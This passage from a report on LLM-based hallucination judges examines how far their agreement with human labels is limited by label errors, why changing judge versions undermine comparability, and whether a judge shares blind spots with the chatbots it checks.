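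Smaller studies of working assistants give mixed results. In *SimXAI* (2026), a judge agreed with people about 90 percent of the time on whether an assistant's responses matched the output of its tools, though this is weaker evidence if nearly all the responses did match. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated the answers of a student policy chatbot from 0 to 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. Its average was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.400 (kappa). As with the older metrics, errors on single replies had largely cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that the judge could replace the human raters.

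### How much judge error is label error

When a judge and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong. Label errors also affected the measured performance of older metrics in *TRUE*, but they matter more as judges improve. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that trained annotators working with long retrieved documents were right about 77 percent of the time individually, and 89 percent of the time when two agreed. A perfect judge scored against labels that are 89 percent correct would appear to be wrong on 11 percent of the examples.

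Atasoy and colleagues tried to measure the effect on two of the news-summary datasets in *TRUE*. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every summary and collected the cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. Two adjudicators then reviewed these cases, with access to the label and both models' reasons. On QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, they reviewed all 41 such cases.

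| Judge | Accuracy with original labels (%) | Accuracy after review (%) | Errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | 96.2 | 29 and 9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0 | 90.2 | 33 and 23 |

By this measure, label errors account for about two-thirds of Gemini's apparent mistakes and a little under a third of GPT-5 Mini's. In the 21 cases where the two models gave the same answer and the label differed, the adjudicators agreed with the models 15 times.

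The published accuracies for SummEval are estimates, because only the first 100 of 242 disputed cases were reviewed. They are also inconsistent with the reported agreement. Both models and the label agree on 92.4 percent of summaries, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy is given as 91.0 percent and Gemini's as 90.7 percent. A model is right whenever it agrees with the label, so neither accuracy can be below 92.4 percent. The method that reproduces the QAGS-C figures gives about 95 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 97 percent for Gemini on SummEval, if the 142 unreviewed cases resemble the reviewed ones.

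All of these figures probably make the judges look better than they are. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, who used their own definitions of hallucination and saw the judges' written reasons next to quoted phrases, which are persuasive. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case was decided by a majority vote that included the two models' verdicts. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so any error all three shared went undetected. A fairer test would have people relabel a random sample without seeing any verdicts.

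Similar doubts apply to gpt-6-sol's many false alarms on RAGTruth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined 1,546 responses whose labels changed in a revised version of that dataset. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing, but the revised labels include at least one unsupported passage. The most common additions were generalisations that went beyond the evidence, followed by errors in numbers or logic. Some of gpt-6-sol's apparent false alarms are therefore likely to be correct.

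But label errors would have to be very common to explain most of the false alarms. Suppose that 10 percent of the 1,732 responses labelled consistent actually contained an error, and that gpt-6-sol detected these at its usual rate. Its actual false-alarm rate would then be about 22 percent instead of 28.8, and it would still flag 29 percent of a chatbot's replies as inconsistent when only 10 percent were.

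### New versions and shared weaknesses

ROUGE gives the same score today as it did in 2004, but a company can replace the model behind a judge at any time. Liu and colleagues could record only the name "gpt-6-sol", not a specific version, so another team cannot be sure of testing the same judge. Accuracy also varies between models. With the same prompt, the three candidates for the faithfulness judge in *EVA-Bench* matched the reference labels on 83.9, 81.0 and 70.8 percent of 137 examples. Scores from different judges, or from the same service a year apart, are therefore not comparable. Developers can remeasure the judge's miss and false-alarm rates on a fixed set of labelled replies whenever the model changes. They can also use an open-weight judge and keep a copy.

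A harder problem is that a judge may miss the same errors that the chatbot it checks tends to make, especially if the same company trained both. Giving the judge the source text reduces this risk somewhat, because the judge then only has to compare two texts and does not have to know the facts. In *K-FinHallu*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 on irrelevant replies written by GPT-4o but only 0.68 on those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may be a sign of this problem. However, GPT-4o's irrelevant replies drifted to another topic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's used a neighbouring fact from the same document, which is harder for any judge to notice. The judges' ranking by score was also roughly the same on both sets, so difficulty explains the gap at least as well as a shared developer does.

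RAGTruth cannot show whether a judge misses more errors from its own company's chatbot, because the dataset's responses come from models several generations older than the judges. An adequate test would have chatbots from several companies answer from the same sources, have people label the replies, and compare how often each judge misses errors from each chatbot.

Two judges can also share weaknesses, which limits the value of a second opinion. In rubric-based grading, a judge checks an answer against a list of requirements. Liu and colleagues cite *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) as evidence that jev and generative judges make overlapping errors on this task, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gains little. The overlap was much smaller on RAGTruth, where pplx and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4 percent of the responses, or 13 percent of the responses that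 at least one of them got wrong. On self-contradictions within a text, that share was 50 percent.
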